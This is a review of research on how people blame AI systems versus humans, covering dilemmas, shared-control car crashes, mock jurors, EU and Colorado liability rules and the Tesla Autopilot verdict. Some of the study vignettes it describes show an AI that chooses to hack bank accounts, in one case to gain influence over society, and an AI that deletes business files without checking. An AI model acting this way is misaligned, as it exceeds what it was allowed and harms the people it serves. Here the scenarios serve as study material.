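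When the researchers made the single miner the repairman's father or the robot's builder, the choice to sacrifice or spare him affected blame more for the repairman than for the robot. Participants blamed the repairman much more for sacrificing his father (52) than for sparing him (30). They blamed the robot only slightly more for sacrificing its builder (38) than for sparing him (32). Participants apparently expected a son to be loyal to his father but did not expect similar loyalty from a robot. This supports the idea that people apply different norms to humans and machines, but the norm here concerns family ties, not the number of lives saved.

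### The switch and the footbridge

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) reports three experiments in which university students rated a railway worker or an AI program on scales from 0 to 100. In the first, 195 students read about a trolley that would kill five people unless it was diverted toward one. They blamed the AI more (44.0) than the human (31.6), and the difference did not depend on whether the agent diverted the trolley. Malle and colleagues' explanation, however, predicts extra blame only for a machine that does not divert it.

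The second experiment used the footbridge version of the problem, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. The 194 students blamed the agent more for pushing the person (53.2) than for doing nothing (38.1), but whether the agent was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

The researchers speculate that pushing someone provokes an immediate emotional reaction, which draws attention to the act itself. Using a switch may provoke less emotion, so people can give more thought to whether an AI should be making such a decision at all. The researchers did not measure emotion or attention.

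The contrast between the two dilemmas is also uncertain. In the third experiment, 236 students judged both dilemmas. They rated the AI's behavior as less permissible than the human's in the trolley case (50.0 against 58.6) but not in the footbridge case. For blame, the difference in the agent's effect between the two dilemmas fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061), and students blamed the AI and the human almost equally overall. The evidence for extra blame of AI therefore comes mainly from the first experiment. Reading both dilemmas may have led students to compare the acts and pay less attention to the agent, but the smaller effect could also mean that the first experiment overstated the difference.

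### Where the dilemma findings conflict

The evidence does not support a general rule that people blame machines more for refusing to sacrifice someone. In the mine, the robot received extra blame for holding back, but in the missile-strike scenario from Malle and colleagues' *AI in the Sky*, the pilot received extra blame for canceling the strike, the choice that avoids sacrificing the child. Between 80% and 83% of responses in that scenario favored launching, whichever agent was deciding, so participants did not expect the machines more strongly to launch.

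The reversal may occur because the pilot belongs to a chain of command, while the repairman acts alone. When the researchers removed most uses of "autonomous" from the drone's description, the difference between the drone and the pilot was no longer significant, possibly because people started to see the drone as part of the chain of command too. Together with the result about the repairman's father, this suggests that relationships and duties matter at least as much as a preference for machines that save the most lives.

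People do not always want machines to save the most lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about accidents in which the rescuer must act. Participants judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. A survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. Observers may want robots to consider who deserves to be saved, which is a more demanding standard than counting lives.

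Differences in method probably explain some of the conflict. The repair robot has a body and a job at the mine, whereas the 2023 experiments described an AI program. Hidalgo and colleagues had each participant judge both agents, which made the comparison obvious and may have changed their answers. It is therefore hard to say which result would hold for a real system, such as software that controls trains.

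### What each explanation predicts

The explanations partly overlap. If people give more weight to outcomes when they judge machines, they should also prefer machines that save more lives, as Hidalgo and colleagues point out. But the explanations' predictions differ enough to compare with the evidence.

| Explanation | Accidents | Discrimination | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People weigh outcomes more for machines | Harsher judgment of AI | Milder judgment of AI if the act seems intentional | Harsher judgment of AI when its choice leads to the worse outcome |
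| People expect machines not to err | Harsher judgment of AI, especially where an ordinary person might also have failed | Harsher judgment of AI if people expect it to be impartial | Harsher judgment of AI whatever it chooses, if people think it should have found a way out |
| People apply different norms in dilemmas | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Harsher judgment of AI when it refuses to sacrifice one to save several |
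| Main evidence | More blame for AI in crashes, but less in hiring and lending errors | Less outrage at AI, with mixed results for blame | Conflicting results |

Discrimination is the best test of whether weighting or expectations better explains these judgments. Many people expect an algorithm to be neutral, so a biased one should disappoint them more than a biased recruiter. The evidence mostly favors weighting, except in Banks's small live study, because people are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, and they see less intention in it. Expectations could still have some effect, but in most of these studies it was too weak to cancel out the difference in perceived intention.

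Both explanations predict a harsher judgment of the algorithm in the case of John's rejected application, because the error was unintended. Participants did find the algorithm's mistake less acceptable, but they blamed the human more, which neither explanation predicts. Some may have thought that blame does not apply to software, as many readers of the drone scenario did. A higher standard can make people more critical of a machine's action without making the machine seem a more suitable target for blame.

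The results from these dilemmas do not favor any one explanation. The original mine experiments are consistent with people applying different norms to machines, but also with people giving outcomes more weight when they judge machines. The first 2023 experiment fits high expectations of machines better, since students blamed the AI more whichever choice it made, but the footbridge experiment found no such difference. In the missile-strike scenario, most participants thought that canceling was the worse choice. If they had given outcomes more weight when judging machines, they should have blamed the machines more than the pilot for canceling, but they blamed the pilot more.

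For car crashes, the weight people give to outcomes and the accuracy they expect are both plausible explanations, and they may work together. An observer could excuse a human driver who meant no harm and still think that a self-driving car should have seen the pedestrian. The same expectation may be why people demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying what observers believe the car can detect while keeping the injury and the perceived intention the same. If people still blamed the car heavily when no driver could have avoided the crash, the weight they give to outcomes would be the better explanation.

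## How blame is divided when people and AI fail together

People usually blame a self-driving car more than a human driver when each crashes alone. But when a person and a machine share control of a car and both make a mistake, people blame the person more. The main evidence on shared control comes from five studies that Awad, Levine and colleagues reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Joint failures also raise the question of whether blaming one party leads people to blame another less.

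### Two drivers, two mistakes

The studies describe a car with a primary driver, who steers, and a secondary driver, who watches and can take over. Either can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, steers while the user monitors it, whereas Toyota's Guardian system monitors while the user steers. In one type of scenario, the primary driver heads toward a pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve, so both make a mistake. In the other, the primary driver is on a safe course, but the secondary driver wrongly steers into the pedestrian. In the first three studies, participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analyzed the two ratings together on a 100-point scale.

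When only the secondary driver made a mistake, that driver's ratings were about 60 points higher than the other driver's, with no reliable difference between human and machine secondary drivers. The other crash studies suggest that a machine would receive extra blame when it alone fails. It may not have here because the mistake was so obvious. Franklin and colleagues also found no clear gap in simple driving situations.

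In each of the first two studies, the human's ratings were about 17 points higher than the machine's when both drivers made a mistake. The regression for the second study implies average ratings of about 75 for a human who was steering and 68 for one who was monitoring, compared with 57 and 51 for a machine in the same roles.

Awad and colleagues conclude that the gap arises because people blame the machine less when it has a human partner. In a car with two machine drivers, the machine's average rating was 68. When the other driver was human, the rating fell to 57 if the machine was steering and 53 if it was monitoring, although the machine did the same thing. Part of this drop may be reasonable, because the same manufacturer may have caused both mistakes when both drivers are machines, and the researchers did not always separate ratings of the car from ratings of its manufacturer.

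People tend to blame the human more than the AI, but the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. It was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. It was also small (3.6 points) in a study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. In the representative sample, 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more, but the subgroups overlap, so their results are not independent. The best estimate is therefore that the American public blames the human slightly more. The 17-point gap comes from paid survey takers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

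### Why a human partner lowers blame for the machine

Awad and colleagues don't settle on an explanation but point to research on how people identify causes. When a voluntary human action and a physical event both contribute to an outcome, people tend to treat the human action as the better explanation. If they see a machine as partly a physical cause, they will focus on the human whenever one is involved. This could explain why the machine receives less blame when a human shares control of the car, but not why a car driving itself receives more blame than a human driver for the same crash.

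Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar shift in responsibility toward the human in four studies of two-member lending teams. Each team had failed in some way, such as by discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants held the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The effect was similar for serious misconduct and for a simple filing error. The researchers attribute it to the AI's perceived lack of autonomy, which makes the human seem like the one who could have questioned the result.

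The effect also appeared in the last study, where participants imagined that they were the employee and rated their own responsibility at 55.6 with an AI teammate and 45.3 with a human one. This is surprising because people tend to avoid blame for failures, and participants could easily have blamed the AI. However, accepting responsibility in an imagined bank has no consequences, and a real employee whose job was at risk might be quicker to blame the software. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their analysis plans in advance.

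Meier and colleagues found that participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, without shifting blame toward the human. The effect of a violation on blame was about the same for humans and machines. The three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously.

The difference may depend on whether people think the human was in charge. In Meier and colleagues' stories, neither agent supervises the other. In Awad and colleagues' stories about cars, one driver supervises the other, but the human received more blame even when the machine was the supervisor, so the assigned roles alone cannot explain the result. People may assume that a human in a car or an office has authority over any machine there, whatever roles the story assigns.

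### An AI that hacks bank accounts

Language models that act as agents create a different kind of joint failure, in which a person sets a goal and the AI decides how to reach it. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies about an AI that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately on scales from 0 to 100.

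In the first study, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI chooses to do so by hacking. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user (78 against 45). They also considered it more of a cause of the losses (80 against 42) and better able to foresee them (68 against 38). Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

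The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user (87) more than the AI (47). When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the illegal method, they again blamed the AI (74) more than the user (50). Giving the AI still more autonomy made almost no difference. When it also chose the goal, reasoning that money would increase its influence over society, average blame was 73 for the AI and 49 for the user.

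The user innocently asked for money while the AI hacked, so the difference in blame could reflect what each did rather than people being harsher toward an AI than toward a human. The third study swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instruction and a human doing the hacking, so that a human and an AI could be compared on the same act. The table shows average blame for each contribution, combining the second and third studies.

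| Contribution | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks accounts on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack accounts when asked to make money | 94 | 74 |

For every contribution, participants blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI. So people can blame an AI that chooses to commit a crime more than the person who gave it an innocent task, but less than a human who makes the same choice. This agrees with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blamed a robot less than an employee for polluting groundwater.

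The gap was largest when one agent followed the other's orders. Being told to hack the accounts seems to excuse an AI but not a human, probably because people think a human could have refused. The human and AI ratings in each row come from separate groups of participants, and those in the third study were about seven years older on average. The age difference probably doesn't explain gaps this large, but it makes their exact size less certain.

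### Whether blaming one party excuses another

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the tests. Average blame for the developer was about 80 in both versions.

Adding the developer mostly reduced blame for the user. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user fell from 50 in the second study to below 40. It fell even though the user in the new story had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have increased blame. Ratings of the AI changed much less.

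The fifth study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the model's blame at 70 and the tool's at 79, while the user's rating fell to 28 even though the request was the same. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user's average blame remained high, at about 88 when the story included the developer and 93 when the AI was split in two. Adding more parties seems to reduce blame for someone who contributed innocently, but not for someone who intended the harm.

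In their third study, Meier and colleagues also found that the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agent was a human or a machine.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested whether an AI that only gives information can reduce a driver's responsibility. Their main study described a driver with an AI assistant that communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and 746 participants rated the responsibility of each on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants held the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and they held the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant, and it did not matter whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel.

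Participants gave the assistant more credit than blame, holding it 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when one occurred. Yet they also said the assistant was a tool, and people might not be expected to hold a tool responsible for anything.

Longin and colleagues then repeated the crash story with 194 participants and a warning system that did not use AI. Participants did not hold this system more responsible when it was active, so the AI label does seem to make people assign responsibility to the device. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' other conclusion, that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility. The driver's average responsibility rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary system. This drop was not significant in their regression, but the confidence interval for the difference in averages excluded zero, running from about 6 to 29 points.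 People may therefore hold a driver somewhat less responsible when any device was supposed to help, even one without AI.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), blaming an AI did not reduce blame for its developer. The 1,153 participants in its three studies judged an AI, the company that developed it and the organization that used it. In one study, an AI rejects a programming job application from a person named Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's AI decides that Taylor is not a critical patient, and Taylor waits eight hours before either receiving medication or dying.

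Lima and colleagues compared participants' ratings with their written reasons. People who wrote that the machine had made the decision, or was to blame, gave it about 1.8 points more blame on a seven-point scale. They also blamed the developer about 0.3 points more, and blamed the user about as much as others did. People who rejected the idea of blaming software gave the AI about 1.4 points less and tended to blame the developer slightly less too. These are correlations, but we would expect the opposite pattern if people blamed the AI instead of its developer.

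The relationship between the parties may help explain the conflicting results. A driver's error and a driving assistant's error are competing explanations for a crash, so evidence against one can reduce blame for the other. A developer made the AI, so a fault in the AI is also evidence of a fault in the developer's work. This would explain why adding the developer to the hacking story reduced blame for the user much more than for the AI. No experiment has tested this account by varying only the relationship between the parties.

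### The AI as a scapegoat for companies

A company could try to escape blame by saying that its algorithm made the mistake. The best evidence that this might work is Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's finding that people forgive algorithms' errors more than humans' errors.

The company benefits here because the failure seems less blameworthy overall, not because the algorithm takes the blame in its place, so this is not quite scapegoating. Customers were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, or did a subjective or interactive task, so a chatbot with a name and a friendly manner may give a company little protection. Joo's finding that a human-like AI helps the company conflicts with this, but it is much weaker.

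Several other results suggest that organizations also get blamed. In Lima and colleagues' hospital studies, Taylor's death increased blame for the hospital more than for the AI or its developer. When the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, such as Taylor's gender, participants blamed the developer and the user more, but the AI about the same. Stojilović and colleagues found that participants blamed a taxi company about twice as much when its car drove itself as when it employed a human driver.

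People also hold owners responsible for what their robots do. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, Washington and Friedman (2025) describe three experiments with 746 people in the United States. In one, a man named Jim has a dog, a robot, a child or a security guard that attacks someone who enters his backyard, either a criminal or an elderly neighbor with dementia. Participants blamed Jim about one point more than his robot on a seven-point scale when the victim was the neighbor, but praised him less than the robot when the victim was a criminal.

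Participants blamed the security guard, however, 1.64 points more than Jim, so they seem to treat a robot more like a pet than like an employee. Washington and Friedman suggest that owners are obliged to prevent their property from causing harm but not to make it do good. If this applies to companies, a company that replaces its guards with robots may receive more of the blame when something goes wrong. But Jim is a private individual, and Washington and Friedman point out that self-driving cars may not fit the pattern, since people often blame the cars heavily and can also blame their manufacturers.

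People who rely on a machine may escape some of the blame for harm it causes. McManus and colleagues found that participants blamed soldiers who handed their duties to autonomous robots less than soldiers who did the same harm themselves. But as the humans became less involved, participants blamed others more.

Professionals who consult an algorithm but make the decision themselves may not be blamed any less for mistakes. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this for judges in two survey experiments, using three representative samples of Americans. Contrary to their expectations, they did not find that the algorithm's advice affected how much people blamed the judge for a mistake, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with it.

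These experiments do not rule out that a company could still use an AI to confuse the public about what happened. Participants usually know which parties were involved, but real customers may never hear of the developer or learn that managers ignored a warning.

### The worker as a crumple zone

The opposite worry is that the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming an operator who had little control protects the technology and the people behind it.

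One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters and cut corners on testing. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

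Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. She argues that regulators certify the autopilot, but nobody certifies how it and the pilots work together. Unless the autopilot failed in a way that the certification process recognizes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Elish's most recent case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Both the car and the safety driver reacted too late. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Elish's idea to AI, the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. Awad and colleagues note that a county prosecutor had cleared Uber of criminal charges, and they expect jurors to favor manufacturers in similar cases.

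These cases show how a moral crumple zone could arise but cannot show how common it is. Elish chose accidents that fit the idea, and she acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes. Newspapers also blame human error for accidents that involve little automation. To show that automation adds to the blame, a study has to compare people who equally lacked control, some with a nominal role in operating the machine and some without.

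*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that observers held people more responsible for an AI's mistake if those people had the option of taking control, even when they lacked the time or ability to use it. The driver of a self-driving car, for instance, might have only a fraction of a second to switch to manual mode. People also preferred to have a manual mode even when the AI was more efficient and the option cost extra. They may pay for a feature that does not help them in an emergency and makes others blame them more.

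The results on shared cars and lending teams support Elish's idea less strongly. The human driver in Awad and colleagues' stories could have avoided the pedestrian, so blaming that driver is not unfair in itself, though it may be unfair that the machine received less blame for a comparable mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues' studies are closer to Elish's idea because nothing indicated that the human was at fault, but nothing indicated that the human lacked control either.

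The experiments therefore support the claim that operators can receive more blame than their control justifies, but they provide less support for the claim that this protects companies. Although people blamed machines and their manufacturers less when a human shared control of the car, Lima and colleagues' participants blamed both developers and users heavily.

An employer can also create this problem by assigning someone to oversee an AI without giving them much choice in what to do. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 people monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. An AI restricted some participants to four, two or one of the six possible actions. The researchers wanted to know how responsible the overseers felt, especially when the AI's restrictions were wrong. They recommend designing oversight so that people have enough knowledge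 and enough influence over the outcome to be morally responsible for it.

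## What the difference means for legal liability

Only a legal person can be liable, so someone harmed by an AI has to sue a person or company. Carro and Lagnado mention two American teenagers who died by suicide after forming dependent relationships with chatbots. Their families blamed the chatbots, but the defendants are the companies that made them. If jurors think an AI deserves part of the blame, they have to assign that part to someone else. Their choice affects how much a company pays and how much the victim receives.

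### Where the AI's share of fault goes

This blame is hard to trace in real verdicts because juries cannot assign fault to the AI itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in an online experiment, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*.

Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An action counts as fault only if a careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. A surgeon who operates with unwashed hands and infects a patient meets all three conditions.

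Each participant then judged two of four stories. In these stories, scammers clone a voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with kidney problems follows an AI's weight-loss plan, an unpublished manuscript leaks after an editor gives it to an AI, or an AI deletes important business files. Participants divided up the fault three times:

- In the first phase, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.
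- In the second, they learned that the AI is not a legal person, and divided the fault among the other three.
- In the third, they learned some of the rules that American courts use to turn fault into payments. They then divided the fault again while a calculator displayed what each party would owe.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. Participants gave it some fault in 25% of all 389 usable answers. They faulted it much more often in the stories about the manuscript (40%) and the deleted files (37%) than in those about the kidnapping (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%). Nguyen and colleagues had written the manuscript and deleted-files stories so that the deployer also helped cause the harm. Participants therefore do not seem to have blamed the AI mainly because the company had done nothing wrong.

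Participants' written reasons show two views of the AI. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the files "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% for the same act, but added that an AI can delete files only if the deployer's settings allow it.

How much mind participants attributed to AI hardly predicted these answers. At the end, they rated how well the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves (agency) and how much those systems can feel (experience). On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the fault they had given the AI correlated 0.12 with agency and 0.11 with experience, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. This does not refute Joo or Dawtry and Callan, who found more blame for machines that seemed more capable, because participants here rated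 their own chatbots and not the AI in the story. Two-thirds also gave the lowest possible rating to both questions about feeling, which left little variation to correlate with fault.

### A worked example

In the first phase, three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way. They gave the author 10%, the deployer 40%, the editor who used the AI 35% and the AI 15%. In the second phase, the three handled the AI's 15% in different ways.

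One participant added the AI's entire share to the deployer's. Another increased everyone's share in proportion, arguing that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". This changes a share of s% to 100s/(100 − a)%, where a% is the AI's share, so the author's 10% becomes 11.8%, the deployer's 40% becomes 47.1% and the editor's 35% becomes 41.2%. The third participant raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but lowered the deployer's to 30%, even though the AI's share was available to redistribute.

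Suppose the leak cost the author $100,000. In many American states, the court reduces the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, and each defendant pays only its own share. Other states apply joint and several liability in at least some cases, which lets the victim collect the whole remaining amount from any defendant at fault. The difference matters when one defendant can't pay, which is often true of an individual user.

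| Fault of author / deployer / editor | Author collects if everyone pays | Author collects if the editor cannot pay, separate shares | Author collects if the editor cannot pay, joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

All three participants started from the same view of what happened, yet the author could collect anything from $30,000 to $90,000. In the few states that still apply contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault receives nothing, so the author would lose the whole claim in all three cases.

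### Two baselines

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of to the deployer. How often this happened depends on how much of that fault the deployer should have borne.

If the deployer should take the AI's entire share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that gave the AI some fault (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If the AI's share should instead be spread in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The second count leaves out two answers that put all the fault on the AI, because they had no other shares to scale up.

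Each baseline has a legal parallel. The proportional baseline treats the AI like a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts and statutes usually divide among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In a 1983 case, a California court raised the remaining parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. But a bankrupt defendant was an independent party, whereas a company chooses to deploy its AI and profits from it. That is a reason to treat the AI's errors as the company's own.

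The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors move blame toward victims and users, because the 73% also includes people who kept everyone's relative shares the same. But the 27% represents only 26 answers, about 7% of all 389, so most mock jurors either never blamed the AI or did not shift its share in this way. No comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some people may have just changed their minds. The experiment also had no version with a human employee in place of the AI, so it cannot show that people redistribute an AI's fault differently from a person's.

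People may also shift blame to victims for reasons that have little to do with AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research by Valerie Hans, who found that civil jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of people who claimed to be injured.

### Whether jurors adjust fault to change the payment

In some American states, victims who are at least 50% at fault recover nothing, while a victim at 49% recovers about half of the loss. Jurors who know this could lower the victim's share of fault so that the victim gets paid. If they do, introducing stricter rules for AI companies would be risky, because jurors might also invent fault to trigger those rules.

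In the third phase, only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned of one of these rules, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who learned only about rules without thresholds. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. In a combined analysis, outcomes favoring the victim became 3.9 percentage points more common (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

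The few participants who moved a party's fault across a threshold did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the full compensation, and justified this by assuming that the company had assured the editor that the manuscript would be safe, which the story did not say. Another reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". These cases suggest that jurors can find reasons for a verdict they want. Real jurors may do this more often than mock jurors, because they have a real victim in front of them and hear lawyers argue about money.

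### How much each legal route leaves to jurors

An injured person can usually choose among several legal arguments, and these differ in how much the jury's own sense of blame matters.

**Negligence** law leaves the most room for this difference in blame to affect the outcome. The victim has to prove that a person or company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury. Jurors decide what reasonable care required and often how to divide the fault. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation tend to rest on common sense, so the habits described in earlier sections can affect the verdict without anyone noticing.

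Legal fault resembles ordinary blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm and had an obligation and the capacity to prevent it, the same facts that matter in the path model. When the answers indicated that one party should be more at fault than another, participants gave that party at least as much fault as the other in 84% of cases, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when participants gave identical answers about two parties, they put the parties' shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. We can therefore predict fairly well which party jurors will hold more at fault, but not the size of the difference, which affects how much each party pays.

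Under **strict product liability**, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was as careful as anyone could expect. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made a classic argument for this in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. This reasoning does not depend on anyone deserving blame, so it answers part of Matthias's worry about a responsibility gap. Jurors still have to decide whether the product was defective, and their expectations of machines can influence that decision. No American state has adopted a strict liability rule specifically for AI products.

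**Employer-style liability** would treat the AI like an employee. When an employee carelessly injures someone at work, the law adds the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for 64%, which exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. Applied to the leaked manuscript, the same rule would always add the AI's 15% to the deployer's 40%, for a total of 55%, and none of the AI's share could fall on the author.

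This route would also prevent a company from using its AI as a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues add that it would remove an incentive to replace workers with software, since the company would be liable either way. But an employer is liable only for an employee's wrongful acts, so a court would need a standard for deciding when an AI has acted wrongfully. Current law has none because an AI cannot be at fault.

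### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), follows the second of these routes. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. What people are entitled to expect can differ from what they actually expect, so a court need not find a car defective just because the public expected it to drive perfectly. The court must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later, but it loses this defense for software and updates that remain under its control. It can still avoid liability by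 proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts will presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

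The directive would prevent some shifts in blame from reducing a victim's compensation, but not all. A company's liability is not reduced even if a third party, such as the user, also contributed to the damage. Companies liable for the same damage can each owe the victim the full amount. But a court may reduce the payment if the victim was at fault, so shifting blame from the AI to the victim could still cost the victim money.

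The directive also covers only some kinds of harm: death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that is not used solely for work, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Of the four stories in the mock-juror experiment, only the weight-loss plan clearly fits. A loan applicant rejected by a biased algorithm would have to rely on other laws. So would a patient who wanted to sue a hospital for using an AI carelessly, since the directive mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain.

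In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new AI liability rules in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, which nobody would excuse as innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, replied that the AI Act already provides enough regulation.

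Directives work mainly through national laws, and many countries were late in passing theirs. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People injured in a country without a new law may at first have to rely on older rules.

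### Colorado's rule for discrimination

In May 2026, Colorado enacted SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and credit. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

If someone sues for discrimination under the state's existing laws and an automated system materially influenced the decision, the court must divide the fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault, and assign none to the AI. The court also cannot shift liability to the person who suffered discrimination unless existing law already allows it.

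Companies cannot defend themselves by saying they used an automated system. A contract also cannot protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own part in the discrimination, unless the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended, in which case the developer is not liable under this rule.

These provisions address the worry that companies will avoid liability by blaming an algorithm, which seems especially relevant to discrimination because people are less outraged when a machine discriminates. But the law creates no new right to sue. It also does not introduce joint and several liability, so if the developer cannot pay its share, the victim may be unable to recover it from the deployer. If lower outrage leads fewer people to complain or sue, a rule for dividing fault will not help those who don't.

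### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on a partly automated car concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

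In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The two compensation awards are Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

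The jury had to decide whether Tesla had sold a defective car or given inadequate warnings, not how much Autopilot itself was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside its lane.

Florida courts have two tests for a product defect: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that Tesla should have won under both. They contend that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that consumers did not expect the missing features, and that braking for objects beside the road could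 cause collisions when there is a false alarm. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

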